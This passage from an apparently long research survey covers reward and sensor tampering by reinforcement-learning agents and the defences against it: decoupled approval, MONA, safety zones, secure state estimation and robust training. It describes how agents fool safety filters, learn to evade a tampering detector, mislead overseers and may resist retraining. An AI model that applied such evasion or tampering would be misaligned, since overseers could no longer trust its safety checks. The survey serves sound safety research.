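where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. With *w* = 0.5, the proposal to move 3 metres costs 2 points and the proposal to move 30 metres costs 420.5, so the learner can now tell them apart. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties often improved performance, though a large *w* did serious harm in a pendulum task. They also note that a penalty changes the goal of the optimisation.

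Penalizing the agent when the filter blocks an action makes the filter part of the objective, because the agent's score then depends directly on what the filter blocks. The proofs that Q-learning ignores a filter no longer apply, since they assume that the expected reward depends only on the state and the executed action. An agent can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions, as the designers intend, or by changing the readings so that the filter passes unsafe actions.

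In the fence example, a robot that has learned to propose the detour still earns 4 points without moving the fence and 8 by shifting it, so a penalty does not make tampering more attractive to that robot. But a robot that keeps proposing the shortcut earns less than 4, so it gains more by tampering. A penalty can also create an incentive to tamper where none existed. Suppose a noisy position signal makes the filter block harmless moves, and the robot cannot predict when. A brief block may barely reduce its reward without a penalty, but if blocks are penalized, the robot would gain from any change to the signal that stopped them, even if it had no use for the road.

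### Drones that get control back

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a different side effect of overrides. They simulated a drone that crosses busy airspace while a pilot or an automatic system sometimes takes over steering. The drone's policy stores recent observations in memory because it has only a partial view of the traffic. During an override, the memory fills with the results of someone else's manoeuvres, and the drone is more likely to crash after it regains control. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one, the collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent. Erasing the memory at the handover made collisions more frequent, because it also discarded useful information.

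One remedy is to give the policy a signal that it has been overridden, along with the action it had proposed. The strongest design reduced collisions after the handover by 74 per cent and interruption-caused mission failures by 69 per cent. These results come mainly from a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

During training, Conrad and colleagues do not credit or blame the policy for proposals that the drone did not carry out. This resembles learning only from executed actions, but a drone might still learn to avoid overrides. The algorithm learns from everything that happens during an override, so it can lower the value of earlier actions that led to one. The drone could not learn to avoid overrides in this experiment, because they came at random times during training, regardless of its actions. A safety filter, however, intervenes in particular states, which an agent can learn to avoid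 or alter.

### Incentives that remain

Conrad and colleagues used PPO, which adjusts a policy directly by estimating how changes to it would affect its return. Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover only the long-run behaviour of algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action. In a small extra test, they tried REINFORCE, a simple forerunner of PPO. It behaved differently from their four other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. Orseau and Armstrong had also left open whether methods like REINFORCE and PPO can easily be made safely interruptible.

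Even an algorithm that ignores its filter can gain by corrupting its reward. The Q-learning target does not depend on the action-selection function, but it includes *R*, as both Sarsa targets do. Falsified readings that raise *R* therefore raise the target. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming the designers supplied a correct reward function. In experiments by Leike and colleagues, Rainbow did not disable the off switch, but in the tomato world it learned to stand in the bucket.

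## Can the objective be designed so that tampering does not pay?

Several researchers have looked for objectives under which an agent gains nothing from false readings. Their results concern rewards and would need further argument to apply to safety limits.

### When any reward might be false

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt-reward decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition. Every state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C* turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

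*R̂*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *R*(*s*)).

In most states, *C* does not change the reward, but in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, the robot observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. An agent is scored by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

The paper's first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward of every state is 1 − *R*(*s*) and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over *t* steps, its expected true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so a policy that does better in one does worse in the other. A robot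 that observes a high reward in the shower and a lower one for baking cakes can't tell which reading is false.

The same pairing would work for a recorded safety cost. A record that shows no breaches on a certain road is equally consistent with a world where the road is safe and one where the road is deadly and the record is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. They assumed that designers can guarantee that some states are not corrupt, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state, can stay in any of them, and has many high-reward states to choose from. Even so, they constructed worlds in which both an ordinary agent and one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward settle in a corrupt state and earn almost no true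 reward from then on. Both agents learn a state's reward only while they are in that state, so if a corrupt state inflates its own reward, no other observation can contradict it.

### Learning about one place from another

Learning becomes possible again if the agent can get information about a state's reward while in a different state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. Now suppose the agent receives a report on both states in each state, and both reports give 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If either reward were different, both states would have to be corrupt, so the reports must be right.

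The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that is guaranteed safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, at most *q* of the reports can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them in the laboratory. Stories that convey human values can meet the second, since an agent could hear them almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In the paper's example, an agent that learns this way ends up preferring a corrupt state.

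The house robot could therefore ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Likewise, someone at the depot could tell the delivery robot that the road is off limits, whatever its position signal shows.

The theorem is of limited use for safe exploration. In its proof, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state and received a report on every other state, and it can always get back from wherever it goes. A robot beside a busy road can't learn this way. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the signal that identifies the state is itself corrupt, as it would be if a position signal were falsified. They also leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change the corruption function, and their example is an agent building a delusion box.

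When an agent has no independent evidence, the same paper suggests optimising less hard. A "quantilising" agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. In a small grid world with four good squares and one corrupt one, ordinary Q-learning ended with an average true reward of 0.009 per step, while the best quantilising agent averaged 0.765. With only one good square, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.378.

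Random choice helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the guarantee covers only average reward, so it does not rule out disasters. If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the paper's formula for the threshold may leave the agent as few as 32 states to choose from. The agent then has about a 3 per cent chance of choosing the corrupt state and staying there permanently. That risk may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but not if the corrupt state is a road.

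### Rewarding the whole history

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward program sees only the latest observation, so it can't tell a fake diamond from a real one. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider a program that receives the full record of observations and actions:

*R*ₜ = *R*(*O*₁, *A*₁, …, *O*ₜ, *A*ₜ).

They show that a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so a reward function with access to the full history can compare each of the agent's actions with the policy's and give reward only as long as they match. The agent then gets the most reward by following the policy, which does the task. In the grid world, such a reward function would give reward only if the agent took one step up, then moved right, and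 then stopped.

This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it gives designers almost no help in finding a useful one. To write this one, they would already need to know the policy, and it would be easier to install the policy directly. They want a program that recognises a completed task however the agent did it, so that the agent can search for a good way to do it. For the delivery robot, the record might contain a motor command, a jolt, and a camera image in which the fence looks further away. The program would have to determine whether the fence or the robot had moved.

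Even the proof's condition can fail. In an unpredictable or unfamiliar environment, a policy usually needs observations that carry some information about the task to be reliable. History-based rewards also can't stop an agent from replacing the reward program, because the original program can't withhold reward after it has been replaced.

Everitt and colleagues prove this result only for rewards. A safety filter built the same way would permit only the actions of one policy the designers already trusted, so the agent could not explore.

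### Rewarding what the agent believes

In response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that learns a model of the world from its actions and observations. The agent then calculates its utility, the score it tries to maximise, from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Someone who wants the dogs to be well has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

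In Hibbard's worked example, the world consists of three on-off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value on 1 per cent of steps. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its output matches the third, which it can work out from what it observed one step earlier. It can also replace both observations with any values. But a single step of false observations would lower its chance of a match on the next step from 100 to 99 per cent, and the errors would build up if it continued, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

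This protection depends on the agent's need for fresh information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continued observation, so it would lose nothing from false observations. He also acknowledges that the paper gives examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

Designers must also specify the utility before the agent has learned its model. If they write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps searching. The agent follows a separate training objective until its model is good enough. This is a serious gap for safe exploration, because the agent explores during that period without the belief-based objective.

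Everitt and colleagues analysed the same idea with causal influence diagrams. They write the reward as *R*(*B*ₜ), where *B*ₜ is the agent's belief state, a summary of everything it has inferred from its history. The reward program has to interpret this summary, which is easy if the summary is a labelled list of probabilities and much harder if it is the internal state of a neural network. If the program misinterprets some belief states and rewards them too highly, the agent can earn reward by entering them.

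A correct interpretation can also become wrong when the agent's predictive model changes. For example, one model might store 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its predictive model, possibly by resisting further training. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such incentive if it plans as though it will always use its current model. Their result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

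That removes the incentive to protect the model, but someone still has to check that the reward program can read the new model. A robot that learns as it explores may update its predictive model constantly, so this check would have to be repeated constantly.

Belief-based rewards work in the fake-diamond world because the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it can clear its view later. A model trained to predict future observations therefore does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds. But a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If the delivery robot's position signal is off by 30 metres and nothing else in its history reveals the error, the robot will believe it is inside the site. A safety cost calculated from that belief would be zero even while the robot stood in traffic.

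The method is more promising when the robot knows what it has done. If it has learned that a certain spot distorts its receiver, it could still correctly believe that it is on the road, and a cost based on that belief would record the breach. This extends the published work, since both papers deal with the agent's reward or utility and not with safety constraints. Everitt and colleagues also left experiments to future work.

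### Feedback on an action the agent may not have taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that works with standard learning algorithms. It uses approval feedback, in which a supervisor scores an action by how good it is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the approval of its next action.

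Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If an action is about to inflate the feedback, and the agent then receives feedback on that same action, the action will look better than it is. The supervisor could avoid this by scoring every action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait:

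1. In state *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its policy. It also draws a query *k*, which is another possible action, independently from the same policy.
2. It carries out *a*, and the world moves to state *s*′.
3. The supervisor gives the query a score *δ*(*s*, *k*). The agent receives *d* = *δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′), where *c*(*s*′) is any corruption caused by the new state.
4. The agent updates its policy by the rule *θ* ← *θ* + *α d* ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*).

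Here *θ* stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, *α* is a small step size, and ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*) is the direction of change in *θ* that makes *k* more probable. The update therefore applies to the query, not to the action the agent carried out.

The corruption depends on *a* but not on *k*, and the agent draws the two independently. The average update therefore splits into two parts:

E[*d* ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)] = E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*(*s*′)] · E[∇log *π*(*k* | *s*)].

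The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. On average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from honest feedback.

The smallest example in the paper has two actions. The supervisor gives the desired action 1 point and the tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent observes 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 points to the feedback on queries about either action, so the desired action averages 6, still 1 point more than tampering, which averages 5.

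This argument assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. If tampering raised scores only for queries about tampering, the agent could still benefit from it. If tampering replaced all feedback with a constant, the agent would receive no information about the supervisor's preferences. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings but suspect that the method may also work under weaker assumptions.

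Independent draws are not enough for Q-learning. When the policy shifts towards tampering, the agent tampers more and also queries tampering more often. Inflated feedback then tends to coincide with queries about tampering, even though the queries do not cause the inflation. Giving larger updates for actions that the agent rarely queries corrects this. In 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favoured the desired action on more than 80 per cent of steps. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval learning in none.

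### Apples, blocks and a tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods in REALab, the simulated world where two movable blocks store the feedback. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well. Kumar and colleagues designed REALab partly as a "unit test", a quick check, before real-world use, of whether a learning algorithm has an incentive to tamper.

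In the main task, the agent controls a figure in a large room. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent reads ever differs by more than 10 from the feedback the system wrote.

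In the table, "secure" means the agent received its training feedback through a channel it could not alter. The results for these agents show what is possible when tampering is not a problem.

| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | Blocks | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Blocks | 26% | 9.5 |
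| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | Blocks | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Blocks | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Blocks | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Secure | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | Secure | 2% | 14.4 |
| Imitation from recorded demonstrations | Secure | 8% | 14.0 |
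| Imitation with demonstrations during the agent's own attempts | Secure | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate roughly measures accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient, the type of update described above, matched that rate. The two imitation agents trained on secure feedback, so their results are not evidence of resistance to tampering. They did much worse when their demonstrations came through the blocks, which Uesato and colleagues attribute mainly to how those blocks worked.

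Much of the improvement came from approval feedback itself. An ordinary approval agent looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to cross the room for a block. It collected apples as intended until its route brought it close to a block, then picked the block up because doing so immediately raised its feedback. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering further, from 18 to 6 per cent with policy gradients and from 26 to 12 per cent with Q-learning.

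The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate went above 0.5. In a test on a separate standard agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned a different way of moving the blocks, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being cut off. Like the Road Runner classifier, the detector worked on familiar behaviour but failed once training had favoured behaviour it missed. The agent tampered slightly more often with the detector than without it, but the difference means little because the standard agents' rates varied by 20 percentage points between training runs.

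Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with decoupled approval, so that detected tampering lowers the agent's reward and undetected tampering does not raise it. Designers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a trained agent. That would be risky if the agent had trained against the same detector, because it might have learned to evade detection rather than to stop tampering.

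These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. Its scores came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true reward, and training lasted roughly 100 million steps. A person could not score that many queries, and would sometimes have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen. The researchers also measured only the agents' final behaviour, whereas safe exploration concerns behaviour during training.

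The experiments covered rewards and approval but did not include unsafe states, safety costs or filters. Approval might still weaken an agent's incentive to deceive a filter. If the supervisor gives a low score to driving on the road, the delivery robot gains no approval by getting past the fence, even if the filter would let it through. But decoupled approval doesn't block any actions, so it would not prevent the robot's first accidental trip onto the road.

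### Removing the reward for long plans

The agent that never blocked the camera in the Camera Dropbox experiment used a related method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to maximise only the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA gives feedback on the action the agent takes. It protects against tampering through the short horizon and a rule that the overseer's estimate must not depend on the action's observed consequences.

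The causal analysis of MONA shows that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent would therefore gain nothing by moving a fence now to use a shortcut later, unless the overseer approved of moving the fence. MONA does not remove the incentive to tamper when the reward comes in the same step. For example, if a fence had already fallen over, the agent could still be drawn to drive through the gap for the immediate reward. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

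The size of an action therefore matters. If "deliver this parcel by the fastest route" is a single action, it could include both moving the fence and driving through the gap. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason to combine decoupling with a short horizon.

A short horizon may also prevent the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that those systems posed limited risks. They found that MONA can work well even when the overseer's foresight is noisy, but tampering can return if the approval depends on outcomes.

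In 2026, Heath began to test learned models as overseers. In the original Camera Dropbox data, an agent with perfect approval did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases. Heath replaced this approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting camera-blocking, and rewarded the agent for the difference between their estimates. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath attributes the low rate to short training, since the pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The agent had barely learned to push one box into a hole and had little chance to learn how to block the camera, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

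## Can the sensors be protected from the agent?

Even an agent that gains nothing from tampering can knock a sensor out of alignment by accident, so engineers can also try to keep the sensors, and the computer that reads them, out of the agent's reach. Most research on trustworthy sensors assumes an outside attacker, and its guarantees hold only if the attacker stays within certain limits. An agent whose own actions cause the false readings may exceed those limits.

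### Separate hardware and independent sensors

Kumar and colleagues point out that in real-world robotics, engineers often physically separate the area where a robot works from the computers that calculate its reward and run the learning algorithm. The researchers compare this to computer security and think careful design may in some cases make feedback impossible to influence. The same should hold for a safety check. If the delivery robot's boundary check ran on a locked computer that the robot's software could not write to, the robot could not alter the check's program.

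The lock protects the program but not its inputs, so running a check on a separate computer makes it no safer if it relies on what the agent reports. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studied monitors for mobile phone networks. These monitors take control from a learned controller and give it to a simple, verified fallback when the network nears a dangerous state. Al-Eryani found that a monitor cannot tolerate any corrupted inputs if it reads only the agents' messages and models of those agents, however well it detects accidental faults.

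The check therefore needs its own sensors, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. Reflections from a wall can distort a satellite position but don't affect a camera, while moving a fence throws off only the camera's position estimate. Adding a second camera from another manufacturer protects against a cracked lens, but if the fence moves, both cameras' estimates will be wrong by the same amount. Separate sensors also have a drawback when the agent causes the error, because it no longer relies on their readings to navigate.

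### Learning from data collected beforehand

An agent can also use offline reinforcement learning, which means it learns only from data collected before it takes any actions. Its actions cannot change existing data, so Kumar and colleagues think it may have little or no opportunity to tamper. The agent also causes no accidents while it learns, because it isn't exploring.

However, they expect real projects to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would let the agent influence its feedback again. Suppose a person drives the delivery robot around the site for 30 days, and engineers train the first policy on those records. The robot then works alone for 30 days, and engineers add its records to the training data. If it knocked a fence panel aside on the tenth day, the next policy may learn from 20 days of quick deliveries along the road with no recorded breach. Engineers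 can at least inspect each batch before using it, which they couldn't do if the robot learned continuously.

### Safety zones around a sensor

Designers can also guard one sensor with others. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a hypothetical, highly capable agent that runs a car factory. The agent's computer stands in a separate building, with five metres of mostly empty space on every side. Detectors mounted on the computer monitor this "safety zone". If a new object enters, they alert human responders, and the agent loses reward. The agent also stops taking random exploratory actions during a breach. A similar zone surrounds the sensor that counts finished cars, and encryption protects the data sent between the sensor and the computer.

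Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a formula for the reward, this time for an agent that makes paperclips:

reward = min(*M*, sensor count) − *β* · *B* · breach.

The breach signal is 1 while something is in a zone and 0 otherwise. *M* is a cap on the reward for each time step, set at a high estimate of honest production, such as 5,000 paperclips. *B* is the most the agent could earn from the sensor over its whole future. If each step's reward counts for 99 per cent of the one before, *B* is 5,000/(1 − 0.99) = 500,000. Without the cap, a false count could be large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty, even if tampering had only a 1 per cent chance of success.

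The cap limits the agent's gain from successful tampering to *B*. If detection is certain, a penalty of slightly more than *B* is enough. But if the agent has a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the detectors, the expected penalty is only 1 per cent of *βB*, so *β* has to be more than 100 to guarantee that the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Holtman's example uses *β* = 200, which makes the expected penalty twice the greatest possible gain. For a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the same *β* would make the expected penalty only a fifth of that gain, and designers would need a *β* of more than 1,000.

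Holtman warns against the simpler approach of making the penalty enormous, because a capable agent would then divert resources from its work to defend the zones against natural disasters and people. This could endanger people who never meant to go near the sensor. Holtman instead suggests adding a decoy button, in its own zone, that earns the agent more than *B* when pressed. The penalty for entering the button's zone is higher than this reward but lower than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the detectors should therefore use it to reach the button first, and pressing the button shuts the agent down.

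The penalty also works only if the agent expects to incur it. In Holtman's thought experiment, an agent paints pink polka dots on one of its robots. It has never seen detector readings for a spotted robot, and it wrongly estimates the chance of detection at 0.027 per cent per time step. Even with *β* = 200, the expected penalty for each step in the zone is then only about 5 per cent of the maximum gain. The agent sends the robot in, and the damage to its software eventually makes the factory explode.

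An agent that learns by trial and error is in a similar position at first, because it knows nothing about the penalty until it has breached a zone. A zone around the delivery robot's fence would not prevent the first bump, but it could stop the robot from learning to repeat it, as long as the detectors registered the bump and the penalty exceeded the value of the shortcut.

Holtman names staged scenes as the main weakness that remains once a protected zone surrounds the counting sensor. The agent may be able to arrange objects in front of the sensor that look enough like finished cars to raise the count. A five-metre zone keeps objects away from the lens, but a useful camera has to see beyond the zone, into the area where the agent works. Holtman proposes letting people update the reward function whenever they discover such a loophole, and removing the agent's incentive to delay the discovery.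 If a robot has moved a fence, people may not discover the loophole until someone finds the robot in traffic. Designers could extend the protected zone to the whole fence, but they would have to do the same for every other object the check relies on.

### Reconstructing the state from partly false readings

Control engineers have a defence that works even if some sensors report arbitrary values. It is known as secure state estimation, and it uses the fact that honest sensors observe the same physical process, so their readings have to fit together. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, write the readings at time *t* as

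*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*),

where *x* is the true state, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *a* is the false part of each reading. The state changes over time according to a known linear rule. At most *s* sensors are corrupt, which means that at most *s* entries of *a* are ever different from zero. Those entries can have any size and follow any pattern.

Engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over a period of time determine its state. It is *s*-sparse observable if this remains true without any *s* of its sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that one can recover the true state despite up to *s* corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2*s*-sparse observable.

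The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Suppose two states both fit the readings, and each requires at most *s* sensors to be corrupted. At most 2*s* sensors are corrupted in either explanation, and the rest are uncorrupted in both. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

For a robot standing still beside a road that begins at 100 metres, the rule amounts to a majority vote. Suppose five sensors each measure its position, and at most two are corrupt. If two report 95 metres and three report 125, the robot must be at 125, because the other answer would require three corrupt sensors. If there are four sensors, and two report 95 and two report 125, either answer could be right. This is why recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupt.

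Unlike a safety margin, secure state estimation can correct sensor errors of any size. But it tolerates only a limited number of corrupt sensors, and the agent can exceed that limit with a single action. Suppose the delivery robot has two satellite receivers and three cameras that judge its position from the fence. It pushes the fence from 100 metres to 120 and drives to 115. This corrupts all three cameras, although none is faulty. They now put the robot at 95 metres, while both receivers correctly put it at 115. An estimator that allows for two corrupt sensors will accept the cameras' position, because they agree and form a majority.

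Shoukry and Tabuada also assume that the set of corrupt sensors stays the same over time. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an attacker needs a relatively long time to take over a sensor and will probably keep control of it for as long as the estimate takes. But a robot's own influence on its sensors can change much faster. It may lose its satellite signal beside a wall and then turn its camera into the sun a few seconds later. If both errors fall within the period that the estimator uses, both sensors count towards the limit.

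### Fewer questions and trusted sensors

Al-Eryani's monitors can tolerate more corrupt inputs than this theory suggests, because a safety check only has to determine whether the system is on the safe side of a boundary, not recover its full state. On the network Al-Eryani analysed, the full state could be recovered with one corrupt channel. A monitor that only had to detect an outage in any single cell could tolerate two, and a monitor of the total load could tolerate three. The gain depends on how the designers define safety, and for some definitions there is none.

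A system can tolerate more corrupt sensors if its designers know in advance which sensors the adversary cannot reach. If these trusted sensors are enough to determine the state, all the others can be corrupt at once. In the same network, three counters that no adversary could influence raised the tolerable number of corrupt channels from two to six. For the delivery robot, one position sensor that it cannot influence would therefore be more useful than a dozen cameras pointed at the fence. Showing that a sensor is out of reach is harder for a robot than for a phone network, because the robot moves among the things its sensors measure.

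When too many channels are corrupt, no monitor that relies on them can give a full guarantee, however much computing power it has. Al-Eryani proves this by constructing a safe course of events and an unsafe one that produce identical readings, so a monitor must either interrupt the safe one or let the unsafe one continue. The best it can do is consider every state that fits the readings and hand over to the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. It then never misses a real danger, but an adversary that can push the system close to danger can control when the fallback takes over.

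### A drone with one false reading

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for drones built on the same principle. The filter tries leaving out each possible set of *s* sensors and checks whether the remaining readings are consistent with each other, allowing for random noise up to a known maximum. Each consistent set of readings gives a plausible position and velocity for the drone. Among the commands that are safe for all these plausible states, the filter picks the one closest to the planned command.

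The drone had eight measurements, two for each direction of position and velocity. If one is corrupt, the filter can't always determine the true position, because that would require the system to remain observable no matter which two measurements are removed. If both measurements of sideways position are removed, the drone can't be located from velocity alone. But the filter can narrow the possibilities to a few small regions.

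In flight tests, the drone followed a path close to the edges of a square area while the researchers altered one of its position readings. With an ordinary safety filter, it left the area when the reading was set to a fixed value, scaled down or shifted by a constant amount, but not when random noise was added. With the new filter, it returned to safety in every case. Under the constant shift, it flew more cautiously near one edge, presumably because a shifted position still agrees with the velocity readings, so the filter had to allow for both positions.

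The second set of readings in these flights was an exact copy of the first, and the researchers altered one of the two sets. The tests therefore did not include the ordinary disagreement between two real sensors or a physical cause that affects both. Tan and colleagues plan to test independent sensors and physical attacks later.

Their proof also assumes that some command is always safe for every plausible state, which they say is hard to verify. In the tests, the drone stopped and hovered when the filter found no such command. Stopping is a sensible fallback for a drone inside a boundary, but it may not be for the delivery robot. If the robot's readings fit both a position on the pavement and one in the middle of the road, stopping is safe only if it is on the pavement.

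### Authenticated satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several signals and from data in those signals about where each satellite is. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers an authentication service that adds cryptographic codes to the broadcast, so that the receiver can check that the data came from the satellites. This makes it harder for an outside attacker to deceive the receiver by broadcasting invented data.

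Authentication does much less to protect against errors that the robot causes, because the robot can cause them without forging a signal. When it parks beside a wall, genuine signals reach the receiver by a longer route. They pass the check, but the calculated position can still be wrong. Authentication also can't catch faults in the receiver's own software or in the site map, because these come in after the check. It can't catch the error if the robot moves a fence either, because that error doesn't involve the satellite signal.

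Al-Eryani makes the same point about phone networks. A handset can deliberately create poor reception and report it accurately. The report passes every cryptographic check because authenticating a channel "does not confer truthfulness of its content". Al-Eryani's monitor can cope with a handset that changes the real state of the network, since the readings still describe that state correctly. The moved fence is worse because the camera's reading, though correct about the fence, is wrong about the road.

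### Training for the worst false observation

Designers can also accept that observations will sometimes be false and train the agent to stay safe anyway. Work on this approach assumes that an attacker can move each observation at most a set distance *ε* from the truth.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to constrained reinforcement learning. It considers errors that build up gradually, such as a position signal drifting to one side, whereas earlier methods mostly treated the error at each step as independent of the last. For each state, the method works out which actions the policy might take if the observation fell anywhere within *ε* of the truth. It then estimates the future safety cost, assuming the agent takes the worst of those actions every time, and trains the policy to keep this estimate within the cost limit. Two further constraints on the sequence of rewards are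 meant to make the agent harder for an attacker to predict.

The tests used a simulated ball and a simulated car that each had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. The table shows average safety costs, where lower is better. The "rival" is an agent trained against an attacker that picks false observations to maximise cost, without planning for gradual drift.

| Task | Drift: no robust training | Drift: rival | Drift: TCRL | Maximum cost: rival | Maximum cost: TCRL |
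|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Against gradual drift, TCRL had the lowest cost in every task, though the improvement ranged from very large in the ball-run task to almost nothing in the car-circle task. The rival method did better in all four tasks against the attacker it had trained with. TCRL also did worse against that attacker than against drift, even though Xu and colleagues call drift the worst case. Training against one kind of error evidently doesn't guarantee safety against another, even when both stay within the same limit.

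*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* tries to prove that a policy is safe instead of relying on a test score. One network in the policy estimates the true state from an image, and another chooses an action from that estimate. The method finds a range containing every estimate that an image altered by up to *ε* could produce, then finds every action those estimates could lead to. It simulates all the resulting futures for a fixed number of steps. If none reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe against alterations up to *ε* over that period, and the method tries a larger *ε*. The method requires access to the true state during training and a way to simulate the effect of any action.

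Both methods could help with small errors that the agent causes but, like a safety margin, neither covers an error beyond the assumed limit. The certificate also applies only to a finished policy. It does not cover a robot that is still learning, because the next update may produce behaviour that nobody has checked.

A moved fence is a different problem for the certificate because the camera observes it with zero error. If the simulator allows the fence to move, the method will simulate the robot going through the gap and find that the policy is unsafe even with perfect observations. If the simulator treats the fence as fixed, the method can certify the policy without testing that case.

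These methods also depend on an accurate record of danger. In TCRL's formulation, the attacker alters what the agent observes, but the safety cost depends on the true state. A real robot would have to compute that cost from sensor readings, which may also be false.

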